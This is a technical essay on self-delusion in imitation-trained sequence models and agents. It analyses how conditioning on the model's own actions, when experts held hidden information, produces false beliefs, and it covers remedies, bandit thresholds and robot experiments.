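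Whether training data are free of latent confounders has little to do with how good the recorded actions are. Random pulls are safe to condition on even though they are poor play, and an informed expert's pulls are unsafe even though they are excellent. Work on in-context reinforcement learning, where a model adapts to a new task through its context alone, often concentrates on quality. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), for instance, trains transformers to estimate the value of each action instead of predicting the recorded one, so that weak or random behaviour in the data does less harm. Hidden information is a different problem, and filtering for better demonstrations may even make it worse.

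### Expert labels for the learner's own histories

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained on labels from a source that knows the task perfectly. This is harmless because the labels never enter the context. Ortega and colleagues also keep labels out of the context in a training method they call counterfactual teaching.

In each training episode, the expert knows θ and the agent doesn't. The agent predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction. The sampled action enters the history and determines what happens next. The expert then reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the agent incurs the log loss on that answer. The training program discards the answer afterwards, so later predictions can't use it.

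Suppose that the agent opens box 1 and then, before seeing what is inside, has to predict which box the expert would choose. The expert names box 1 in half of these episodes and box 2 in the other half, so the agent learns to predict 1/2. In general, the agent's past actions carry no information about θ during training, and the lowest expected loss comes from

$$P_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}) = P_{\text{expert}}(a_t \mid do(a_{1:t-1}), o_{1:t-1}).$$

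The left side is the agent's prediction. The right side is the probability that the expert would choose $a_t$, with the agent's past actions treated as interventions. The network still conditions on its whole history as usual, but because of how the training data were generated, conditioning now gives the same answer as intervening.

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects nearly the same data by having an expert label the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. They designed it to correct covariate shift, the mismatch between those situations and the ones in the expert's recordings. Ortega and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Removing confounding still requires the labels, however large the model or the set of recordings.

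*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) combines the two lines of work. An expert with privileged information labels the learner's own histories, and the paper proves that in compliant histories these labels are what a posterior sampler would need. Training begins with an empty context, so the history contains no informed actions at the start. The guarantee covers only the kinds of history that arise in training.

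Correct labels can still teach a student very little. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a student writes a string of *T* random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher sees the finished string and recommends its last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string, it would always succeed. But the last bit is independent of everything the student wrote before it, so at each position the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A student trained on these recommendations therefore keeps writing random bits, and for ten bits its chance of success remains about 0.2%.

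Ordinary imitation would have solved this task, because a model trained on the teacher's own strings would sample the first bit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds. Success depends only on the string, so there is no hidden fact about the world for the model to be wrong about. When there is no confounding, preventing a model from treating its own actions as evidence can therefore remove useful coordination between those actions.

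### Inferring what the expert knew

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the agent samples a different action from the recorded one, because the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have followed the agent's action. Another recording may begin with that action, but it could come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and noted that even a data set containing every possible sequence wouldn't solve it.

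Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with exploration. Their agent first acts in the environment without access to θ. An inference network learns from the resulting histories to estimate a latent variable that explains how the environment responds. Because the exploratory actions never depended on θ, the optimal network uses only the environment's responses as evidence, as the intervening posterior does. The researchers then apply the network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to predict the expert's action from the current state and the estimated latent variable. In use, the agent alternates between updating the estimate and acting on it.

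In a test on Ortega and colleagues' five slot machines, with episodes of 100 pulls, a network trained by ordinary imitation closely matched the theoretical conditioning policy, including its tendency to get stuck on one machine. The new method closely matched the intervening policy.

They also built three confounded control tasks. In one, the controls for a lunar lander's left and right engines may be swapped. In the other two, the imitator gets only noisy hints about a running robot's target speed or a four-legged robot's destination. Ordinary imitation did much worse in all three than an imitator that could see the hidden values. DAgger quickly approached that imitator's performance. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. The four-legged robot sometimes sets off in the wrong direction, and DAgger has an advantage there because the expert shows it how to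 recover.

These results used an unlimited supply of expert recordings, generated during training. The method also needs an environment that is safe to explore and a latent variable that stays fixed throughout an episode. Driving doesn't meet that last requirement if only one stretch of the road is icy.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough when there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, and every combination of state and action keeps recurring in each one. Real data can only approximate these conditions. When they hold, one can work out from a single recording both how its environment responds and what its expert does. The agent then compares how its own environment has responded with the responses in each recording, and imitates the experts whose environments fit best.

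Other recent methods rely on additional assumptions instead of exploration. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) considers data that lack the context behind the recorded actions. It corrects the estimated rewards using proxies, which are observed variables related to the missing context. Anyone using this method still has to establish that suitable proxies exist.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

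An agent can also replace the expert's data with its own. Data from an expert lead a model to predict the outcome of an action *a* by averaging over $P(\theta \mid a)$. If the model chooses *a* without seeing θ and the real environment supplies the outcome, the average in the new data is over $P(\theta)$ instead:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta).$$

In the prize-or-frog problem, frogs now turn up half the time, and a model trained on these data learns to expect them.

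Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they need at most 15 moves. A small transformer learned from a record of the starting positions, the switches flipped and a token for success. It could learn the ten fixed digits but not the five random ones. But when an expert flips one of those five switches, the new position is always correct, so the model also learned to treat a flip as evidence of the code.

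The researchers then let the model play, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and trained it further on the results. Their measure of delusion, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. It is zero when the two agree, and 1.386 when a model is certain of success but the true chance is one in four. The proportion of locks the model opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert data had been valuable despite the confounding, since a model trained only on random play opened about 0.05%.

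The small gain isn't surprising if the model continued to flip each uncertain switch at most once. Such a sequence passes through no more than six of the 32 possible settings, which limits success to about 19%. Better-calibrated predictions should have encouraged the model to keep trying other settings, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that they did, but the improvement is less than one percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that retraining corrects the false belief, and only weak evidence that it makes the agent more capable. (In a separate experiment with noughts and crosses, retraining did improve play, but the problem there was predictor-policy incoherence, which comes from uncertainty about the agent's own future moves.)

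The outcomes in the training data have to come from outside the model. If the model also wrote the contents of the box, retraining on those sequences would only reinforce the error. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about language models that learn from web pages full of their own text.

Mixing old and new data only partly solves the problem. If half of the recordings come from the expert and half from the model, and nothing marks who acted, the best predicted probability of a prize is 0.75, which is too low for the expert and too high for the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an item and its self-generated version as different symbols. A history of three binary items can then take 64 forms instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

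Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on human ratings of their outputs, is a related process. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it may reduce self-delusion in the same way. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a philosophy-of-science preprint about models of the GPT-3.5 generation, argues that it leaves the underlying confounding in place. Esanu says the feedback reduces exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model trains on other people's text but then continues its own, without teaching the model to separate its actions from its observations. Esanu later allows that such training can help "partially".

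The preprint contains no experiment, and part of its argument rests on a mistaken comparison between counterfactual teaching and teacher forcing. Teacher forcing, a common training practice, gives the model the correct previous word, whereas counterfactual teaching keeps the model's own action in the history. Esanu also says the remedy requires a recurrent network, but Ortega and colleagues explain that a transformer reading the whole history would also work.

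But Esanu is right that human feedback doesn't guarantee the kind of data that worked for the padlock. That game showed accurately whether each attempt had opened the lock, while a human rating depends on what the rater knows and likes. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that hidden factors, such as emotions and social norms, influence preference data. Suppose a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper and then builds on the guess. A rater who knows the real author can penalize the answer, but one who doesn't may reward it for sounding confident.

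## How informative must the observations be?

When recordings come from experts with private information, and nobody can relabel or replace the recordings, an agent's remaining protection is to observe so much that its own actions hardly matter as evidence. Ortega and colleagues set no threshold for this. This section uses their definitions to derive bounds and thresholds that are not in their paper, first for a single action and then for an agent that acts many times.

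### A single action

Suppose the model's belief given the history, $P(\theta \mid h)$, is correct so far, and the model samples an action from its own prediction. Conditioning moves the belief to $P(\theta \mid h, a)$, while intervening leaves it alone until an observation arrives. The size of the unwarranted move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs. For distributions *P* and *Q*, this is the average of log(*P*/*Q*) when the cases come from *P*. Averaging it over the actions that the model might sample gives

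$$\sum_a P(a \mid h)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid h, a)\,\|\,P(\theta \mid h)\big) = I(\Theta; A \mid h).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the latent variable θ and the expert's action. It measures how much an observer would learn about θ, on average, from seeing the expert's next action. So the model's false update is on average exactly as large as the justified update of someone watching a real expert. In the prize-or-frog problem, both are one bit.

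Mutual information can't exceed the entropy, or uncertainty, of either variable:

$$I(\Theta; A \mid h) \le H(\Theta \mid h) \quad\text{and}\quad I(\Theta; A \mid h) \le H(A \mid h).$$

The bound by $H(\Theta \mid h)$ quantifies the exemption for informative observations. If the history leaves little uncertainty about θ, there is little room for self-delusion. The other bound covers situations where almost any expert would do the same thing. If the data are compliant, the mutual information is zero however much uncertainty about θ remains. The bounds can be loose. For example, with an expert who picks the right box nine times in ten, and no other evidence, the uncertainty about θ is one bit but the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

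Adding a label to the prize-or-frog problem shows how a given amount of uncertainty affects forecasts. The label says which box has the prize and is right with probability *r*. The expert still knows where the prize is. The model thinks the labelled box has the prize with probability *r*, so it opens that box with probability *r*. Whichever box it opens, it then expects the prize with certainty. Its true success rate is $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, so its forecast is too high by $2r(1-r)$ on average.

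| Label is right with probability | Uncertainty about θ | Forecast of success | True success rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The average error is only 0.02, but it is very unevenly spread. When the label is 99% reliable, the model follows it 99 times in 100, and its forecast is then off by only 0.01. In the remaining case, it samples the other box and forecasts a 100% chance of finding the prize there, although the true chance is 1%. The forecast is therefore off by 0.99 when the model has chosen badly and an accurate forecast would be most useful for detecting the mistake.

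The average error therefore depends on how the agent picks its actions. If it always took the most probable action instead of sampling, it would never open the unlabelled box, and its error would be 0.01 every time. If it opened a random box in one decision out of ten, the average error would rise to about 0.07. The identity above holds only for actions sampled from the model's own prediction. An action to which the model assigned a low probability can produce a much larger false update, so making such actions more common weakens the protection.

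Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the details of the problem. The average error in the probability of any later event is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where *I* is the mutual information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Guaranteeing an average error below 0.01 this way requires a mutual information below 0.0002 nats. This is far stricter than necessary for the boxes, where a label that is right 99.5% of the time is enough, even though it leaves about 0.03 nats of uncertainty. A designer who knows only the entropy will therefore demand much better observations than one who can work out the actual problem.

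All of this assumes that the belief was correct before the action. A conditioning model that has just opened a box has no uncertainty left, so anyone relying on its own entropy would wrongly conclude that its next action was perfectly safe. Finding out what happens over many actions requires tracking the false evidence as it accumulates.

### Five slot machines

Ortega and colleagues' example with repeated actions uses five slot machines. One machine, chosen at random, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best but picks it with probability only 0.6, and picks each of the others with probability 0.1. The model receives only the pulls and the payouts.

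The paper shows three 20-round runs for each way of updating. Arm 1 is the best arm. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and received five payouts. In another, it mostly pulled arm 2 and kept doing so through the last five rounds, which produced no payouts. In the third, it settled on arm 1. In all three intervening runs, the agent tried several arms before concentrating on arm 1, which accounted for 14 of the runs' last 15 pulls.

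These runs are more repetitive than the paper's probabilities would suggest. The expert never picks any arm with a probability above 0.6, so neither does a model that averages over what the expert might do. Eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3 would happen at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The program that produced the table may have used a more reliable expert or sharpened the probabilities before sampling. Either way, the runs are best treated as an illustration, and the consequences of the stated probabilities have to be worked out separately.

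Consider how one pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any other arm. The conditioning model first multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because an expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other arm. It then multiplies them by 3 if the arm pays out and by 1/3 if it doesn't. A payout therefore raises the odds by a factor of 18, and a failure raises them by

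$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2.$$

A failed pull raises the model's probability that the arm is the best from 0.2 to 0.33. If the model pulls the same arm again and keeps failing, the probability reaches 0.5 after two failures, 0.67 after three and 0.89 after five. An intervening model uses only the factors of 3 and 1/3, so its probability would fall to 0.08 after the first failure and to about 0.001 after the fifth.

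Five failures in a row are strong evidence against an arm, and the conditioning model updates fully on them. But it also updates on the pull that led to each failure, and it treats that pull as stronger evidence for the arm than the failure is against it.

For a failure to count against an arm, the odds from the feedback have to exceed the odds from the action. Let *s* be the probability that the best arm pays out, and also the probability that a worse arm fails to. With this expert, the requirement is

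$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6, \quad\text{so}\quad s > \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

The arms in the example have *s* = 0.75, well short of that. Every pull raises the odds of the pulled arm, whatever the result, so an agent that always took its most probable action would never leave the first arm it tried. It would be right only one time in five and would do worse here than an agent that samples.

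### When a false belief sustains itself

An agent that samples will sometimes try other arms, and a payout from the best arm may still correct a false belief. Whether the belief lasts therefore depends on all the evidence the agent gets in a typical round, including evidence from actions that don't fit the belief.

Let *c* be the true value of θ and *j* a false value of which the agent has become nearly certain. Write $\pi_j$ for the expert's action probabilities when θ is *j*, and $P_j(o \mid a)$ for the corresponding probabilities of observations. The agent now acts almost exactly according to $\pi_j$, but the world responds according to *c*. In an average round, the logarithm of the odds of *j* against *c* changes by

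$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi_c) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_j(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_c(o \mid a)\,\|\,P_j(o \mid a)\big).$$

The false belief sustains itself when this drift is positive. The KL divergence between the action probabilities is the false evidence for *j*. It measures how much more the agent's behaviour resembles that of an expert who knows that θ is *j* than that of an expert who knows that θ is *c*. The sum is the real evidence against *j*, with each action weighted by how often an agent that believes *j* would take it.

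In the five-armed bandit, the false evidence is 0.6 × ln 6 − 0.1 × ln 6, or about 0.90 nats per round. Only arms *j* and *c* can distinguish the two beliefs, and the agent pulls one of them in 70% of rounds. Each such pull yields 0.5 × ln 3, or 0.55 nats, so the real evidence averages 0.38 nats per round. The drift is therefore about 0.51 nats per round in favour of the false belief, so the odds of that belief typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 each round.

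The same calculation fits Ortega and Braun's older simulation with two worlds, where some runs settled on the wrong world. In each round, the actions supply 1.76 nats of false evidence and the observations supply only 0.08 nats of real evidence, so it would have been surprising if the agent had reliably recovered.

The condition also shows how a designer could change the outcome. If every pull in the five-armed bandit gave two independent readings of the payout instead of one, the real evidence would double to 0.77 nats, which is still too little to make the false belief collapse. Three readings would give 1.15 nats, which is enough. So whether observations are informative enough depends partly on how many arrive for each action, and an amount of information that is ample for a slow agent may be too little for one that acts more often between observations.

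### A wrong model of one's own behaviour

A positive average drift doesn't prove that an agent can stay wrong forever, because chance could still correct it. Economists have studied this question as misspecified learning, in which an agent updates by Bayes' rule but the truth isn't among the hypotheses it considers. A conditioning agent is in this position because all its hypotheses imply that θ influenced its actions, when in fact θ influenced them at most through earlier observations.

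Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, with enough data, the belief of someone who only watches concentrates on the hypothesis that fits best, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who thinks the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The observer ends up certain of 0.6. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well, and the belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

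An agent's belief guides its actions, which affect the data it sees, so the best-fitting hypothesis may depend on what the agent already believes. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines this equilibrium as a steady state in which the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data that this behaviour produces. If behaviour converges, it converges to such a state.

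The later review gives the example of a worker who overrates their ability. Output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by an unknown return, plus some noise. Suppose the worker's true ability is 1 but they believe it is 2, and the true return is 1. With an effort of 1, average output is 2, but the worker expects 3 times the return, so they conclude that the return is only 0.67. Effort now seems less productive to them, so they put in less. At an effort of 0.5, their best estimate of the return falls further, to 0.6, which seems to confirm that they were right to cut back.

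A sequence model that samples its actions isn't maximizing anything, but Esponda and Pouzo note that their analysis also covers choice rules that aren't optimal. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, go further and leave decisions out of the model. They require only the true distribution of signals, which may depend on the current belief, and the distribution the learner expects under each hypothesis. A signal can be an action together with its outcome. In the bandit, signals have to include both, because the conditioning agent is wrong about where its actions come from but right about each arm's reward distribution.

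When an agent is certain that the wrong arm *j* is best, that false hypothesis fits the agent's pulls and payouts better than the true one does. The hypothesis that *j* is best fits the pulls perfectly but mispredicts the payouts, for a misfit of 0.38 nats per round. The true hypothesis fits the payouts perfectly but not the agent's own pulls, because it implies that an expert keeps pulling a bad arm, and its misfit is 0.90 nats. The hypothesis that any one of the other three arms is best mispredicts both, for a total of 1.01 nats.

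Frick and colleagues prove that a belief that fits strictly better than every alternative in this sense is locally stable. For any probability below 1, an agent that starts close enough to certainty in *j* will converge to *j* with at least that probability. An agent with no initial preference can get that close by chance, since every pull of *j* raises the odds of *j* whether or not the arm pays out. The bandit agent therefore has a positive probability of believing in a wrong arm forever, despite endless feedback. If the drift runs against a false belief, an agent near that belief eventually moves away from it, although this may take a long time when the drift is slight.

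For bandits of this kind, the dividing line turns out to be very simple. Let the expert pick the best arm with probability *p* and each other arm with a smaller probability *q*. The condition for a self-sustaining false belief becomes

$$(p-q)\,\ln\frac{p}{q} \;>\; (p+q)\,(2s-1)\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The two sides are equal exactly when *s*/(1 − *s*) = *p*/*q*. This threshold, at which a single failure begins to count against an arm, also determines what happens in the long run. When the feedback odds are higher than *p*/*q*, the true arm fits better than every wrong arm whatever the agent believes, even if its belief is mixed. Another theorem from the same paper implies that the agent then becomes certain of the true arm with probability 1, provided its initial belief doesn't rule out any arm. When the feedback odds are lower, any wrong arm can become a permanent delusion.

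That result depends on the symmetry of the bandit and on a finite number of hypotheses. In other problems, the drift condition still identifies false beliefs that can last, but even if no false belief meets the condition, the agent isn't guaranteed to find the truth. Frick and colleagues point out that even when only one belief is locally stable, an agent won't necessarily converge to it from every starting point.

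A more practical concern is that the agent may stop getting observations as it becomes confident. Suppose a model that imitates a doctor has become confident that a patient is healthy. If a doctor who knew the patient was healthy would order no more tests, the model orders none either, and so receives nothing that could contradict its belief. The drift condition counts only the evidence the agent collects, however much information about the patient is available. The real evidence is therefore zero, and even the slightest false evidence from the model's actions is enough to sustain the belief.

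Frick and colleagues find a similar fragility when information is costly. In one of their examples, a person pays for feedback on their own ability, seeks less of it as they become more certain, and interprets it with a slight bias in their own favour. In the long run, the person becomes convinced that their ability is the highest possible, whatever it really is. Without the bias, they would have learned their true ability. A small error in the model can therefore have a very large effect when an agent gathers less evidence as it becomes more confident.

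An agent that plans ahead may still not run the experiments that would correct its beliefs. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) shows that an agent can settle permanently on an action, however much it cares about the future, as long as that action is strictly the best response to every belief that best fits the resulting data. Once the agent is sure enough, it no longer expects to learn anything from an experiment. The agents in the paper are mistaken about the outcomes of actions but know that they chose the actions themselves, so the result applies to self-delusion only by analogy.

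### Latching and sharp transitions

Swamy and colleagues studied the five-armed bandit while varying two probabilities: that the expert makes a mistake, and that the feedback on whether an arm was correct is wrong. They use the term "latching" for when an agent gets stuck repeating its own earlier action because it reads that action as an expert's choice. They compared two exact Bayesian learners that differ only in whether they count their own actions as evidence. For each setting, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether the learner ended up making more mistakes than the expert.

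The intervening learner matched the expert except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in one region of settings and failed in another, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 steps of feedback it was still right only one time in five.

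Swamy and colleagues worry that this sensitivity makes the failure hard to predict and guard against. In the bandit itself, though, the odds rule gives the position of the boundary. With five arms, it requires feedback of the following quality:

| Expert picks the best arm | Odds against any one other arm | Feedback must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 76 | 98.7% |
| 90% | 36 | 97.3% |
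| 80% | 16 | 94.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 85.7% |
| 40% | 2.7 | 72.7% |
| 20% (random) | 1 | 50% |

A small change in how often either the feedback or the expert is right can change whether a model can safely condition on its own actions. If the feedback is right 95% of the time, the model can safely do so after learning from an expert who is right 80% of the time, but not after learning from one who is right 90% of the time. The boundary between safe and unsafe cases may look slightly less sharp in runs of 2,000 steps, because the drift is weak near it and chance can dominate for a long time.

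In the experiment, conditioning tolerates worse feedback when the expert makes more mistakes, which is surprising but consistent with the table. Swamy and colleagues explain this through density ratios, which compare how likely a sequence of actions is under the expert and under the learner. A clumsier expert's behaviour is closer to random pulling, so the ratios are lower, and earlier work had shown that ordinary imitation succeeds when they are low. In terms of evidence, a clumsy expert's choice reveals less about the best arm, so the model has learned to infer less from any choice, including its own.

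However, imitating a poor expert still gives poor results. The test was whether the learner did as well as the expert, and a model that imitates someone who is right 60% of the time will be right about 60% of the time, even when it knows the best arm. The danger is greatest with the experts whom developers would most like their models to imitate.

Agents with more actions to choose from need better observations, because an informed expert's choice is stronger evidence when there are more alternatives. In the example, an expert who is right 60% of the time spreads the remaining 40% over four wrong arms, which gives odds of 6. With 50 arms, each wrong arm gets less than 1%, the odds rise to about 74, and the feedback has to be right 98.7% of the time.

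Practitioners knew about latching before anyone analysed it in a bandit. Swamy and colleagues cite reports, the first from 2006, of driving systems that kept repeating their earlier steering, braking or acceleration. Language models do something that looks similar. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the small model Gemma2 2B played ten-armed bandits and tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its context, even when its rewards were low. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek two equally good arms, labelled X and Y. The models almost always began with X and persisted with it after early wins, while human players divided their choices about evenly.

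Repetition alone doesn't establish self-delusion, since a simple habit of copying the recent past would also produce it. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided the repetition, and became less certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context. It did, however, settle on an arm that had given high rewards and stop trying new ones after about ten steps. If the repetition came from accurate inference about informed experts, one would expect a larger model to show more of it, so the decrease with size suggests copying, at least in this case. The other experiment is even weaker evidence of self-delusion, because with two equally good arms a player loses nothing by staying with the first.

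## What if the informative observations come only after the agent has acted?

A robot finds out how heavy a box is only by starting to lift it. In tasks like this, the agent must act before it has good evidence about the latent variables, and its uninformed first actions stay in the history. When informative observations arrive, a conditioning model combines them with those actions, which it treats as an expert's choices.

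Suppose a road is equally likely to be icy or dry, and the drivers in the recordings knew which. They drove slowly 90% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on a dry road. The car has an ice detector that is right 99% of the time. If the detector gives a correct reading before the model's first action, the model assigns the true condition a probability of 0.99.

Now suppose the reading comes after the model has sampled three actions. Each slow action multiplies the odds of ice by 9, and each fast action divides them by 9. With probability 0.365, all three actions suit the wrong condition. Together they favour that condition by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, while a correct reading favours the true condition by only 99 to 1, so the model ends up 88% sure of the wrong condition. An intervening model would assign the true condition a probability of 0.99 in both cases.

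An infallible detector would outweigh any amount of false evidence of this kind. The agent would have the right belief from then on, and the only remaining harm would be whatever its first three actions had done to the car.

### Recovering from early mistakes

Swamy and colleagues consider latent variables that stay fixed throughout an episode, and ask whether a learner's average reward per step approaches the expert's as episodes get longer.

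Their guarantee for matching the expert has two main conditions. One is identifiability, which means the history must eventually reveal everything about the latent variable that matters for judging an action. This is a strong demand because it has to hold whichever allowed policy is acting. An imitation doctor that stops ordering tests would violate it. To prove that the five-armed bandit meets this condition, Swamy and colleagues make the learner occasionally pull an unintended arm, so that it keeps collecting evidence about every arm.

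The other condition is recoverability, which means that a single wrong action loses at most a constant *H* of reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *H* is small if a wrong action only makes a robot run briefly at the wrong speed, but it is about as large as all the reward left in the episode if the robot can fall over and never get up.

The result bounds the long-run gap between the expert's average reward and the learner's. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ be the mismatch between their actions at step *t* of the learner's own rollouts, and $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ the mismatch at step *t* of the expert's recordings. Let δ(*t*) measure how much the history still leaves unrevealed at that step. A learner trained on its own rollouts has

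$$\text{gap} \;\le\; H \times \varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains in the long run. For a learner trained only on demonstrations, the bound is

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big[\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta(t)\big].$$

The first bound leaves out early errors because each reduces reward by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long episode. A learner that has only seen demonstrations has no training in what to do after its own mistakes, so the proof has to allow for a mistake that reduces reward at every remaining step. For example, if the error at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), its average over the first 1,000 steps is about 0.0065 and keeps falling towards zero as the episode gets longer, but its sum is about 6.5 and grows without limit.

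The learner doesn't always need an expert to label its histories. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound, without the factor *H*, for methods that compare the rewards in the learner's rollouts with those in the expert's recordings. These methods need only the recordings and an environment to practise in.

A learner trained on demonstrations can do much better than its bound, but for some problems the bound is tight. One example is a path along a cliff, where a learner that falls earns nothing for the rest of the episode. If it steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs after that, its error probabilities add up to 0.1, and it loses 10% of the expert's reward however long the episode lasts.

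Swamy and colleagues use a version in which the learner steps off the path at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Their calculation adds up the losses as if the learner could step off repeatedly, which gives an infinite gap even though the learner can't lose more than all of the reward. When this is corrected, the chance of remaining on the path after *t* steps is 1/(*t* + 1), so the learner still eventually loses nearly all of the reward, although its error rate approaches zero.

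However, the cliff problem has no hidden information, so it shows the harm irreversible mistakes can do but has no bearing on self-delusion. Training on its own rollouts also wouldn't help a learner that had already fallen. The bandit is better evidence about latent confounders, because the conditioning learner could switch arms at any time but still settled on a wrong one.

### Two simulated robots

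Swamy and colleagues also tested more realistic control problems, using two standard simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant. Each had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The expert could see the target, but the HalfCheetah learner could see only whether it was running above or below that speed. The Ant learner had no information about the target for the first 200 steps, and then the simulation revealed it.

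The researchers trained each robot by behavioural cloning and by DAgger, with and without a short history. The versions with a history received the last five states and the last four actions, while the others received only the current state. Cloning used 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. DAgger started with the same demonstrations and added the learner's own rollouts, labelled by the expert, in nine rounds.

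Adding the history lowered the cloned policy's reward on both robots. DAgger's reward did not fall, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. When the simulation revealed Ant's target at step 200, every method's error dropped, and DAgger's dropped the most.

The comparison between cloning and DAgger isn't quite fair, because DAgger ended up with eight to ten times as many trajectories. That doesn't affect the comparison of each method with and without a history. However, there were only 25 demonstrations, so the cloned policy with a history might also have overfitted to its longer input. The results are averages of four runs.

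The Ant experiment is also a less direct test of self-delusion than it may seem. A few steps after step 200, the five-step history contains only states in which the target is visible. The target is then no longer latent, so a perfectly trained model could safely condition on its own actions. If the history still hurts performance then, the more likely cause is that the robot's early mistakes have put it in positions the expert was never in.

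HalfCheetah is the better test because its target stays hidden throughout. But even the learner without a history has misleading evidence about the target. In the recordings, the expert presumably soon reaches the target speed, so the robot's current speed is a good clue to the target. A cloned policy that relies on this clue will treat whatever speed it has reached as the right one. This would help explain why cloning did poorly even without a history. It also means that deleting past actions from a model's input isn't enough to prevent self-delusion, since their effects remain visible in the state.

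### When the latent variable keeps changing

A robot's hidden target speed stays the same for a whole episode, so evidence about it accumulates. But many latent variables change as the agent acts. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines this case for experts trained in a simulator with access to its full state, and imitators that get only imperfect observations.

In the theoretical model, each observation identifies the hidden state except with some small probability, such as 1%, when it can be arbitrarily misleading. If the state changes deterministically, each observation helps to interpret the others, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially. An imitator with correct beliefs then loses total reward proportional to that small probability, however long the episode is.

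If the state changes at random, old observations may give no information about the current state, so the imitator faces a new 1% risk of confusion at every step. In the worst case, the difference between the expert's behaviour and the best possible imitator's grows in proportion to the number of steps, until they behave very differently. Even an intervening agent can't avoid this loss, because the necessary information is missing.

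In simulations without random disturbances, cloning was competitive with DAgger on an easy walking task but did worse on two harder ones, a dog and a humanoid. When Song and colleagues added noise to the motors, a longer history didn't help DAgger handle the noise, and ordinary reinforcement learning without an expert overtook DAgger as the noise increased.

A robot with noisy motors also learned more from an expert trained with even noisier motors than from one trained for its actual conditions. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues attribute it to smoother experts, whose actions depend less sharply on details the imitator can't see, so the imitator can better predict them from its own observations. The clumsy bandit experts were safer to imitate for a similar reason, but the robot imitators also earned more reward.

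### Confounding and covariate shift

Covariate shift, in which small errors lead an agent into unfamiliar situations where it makes more errors, can look just like self-delusion. A car that keeps braking for no reason might have inferred a hazard from its own braking, or it might be in a situation its training didn't cover.

But self-delusion can also happen in familiar situations. In the prize-or-frog problem, the history "box 1" occurs in half of the recordings, yet when the model itself chooses box 1, its next forecast is still wrong.

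Covariate shift shrinks as the model fits the expert better, and without a latent confounder it disappears when the fit is perfect. The bias from a latent confounder remains even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) derives this bias for an expert who reacts to a latent variable. Cloning averages the expert's responses over the values of the latent variable that typically accompany the observed state. If something else had set the state, the correct average would be over the variable's overall distribution. The two averages usually differ when the state and the latent variable are associated, and collecting more recordings makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

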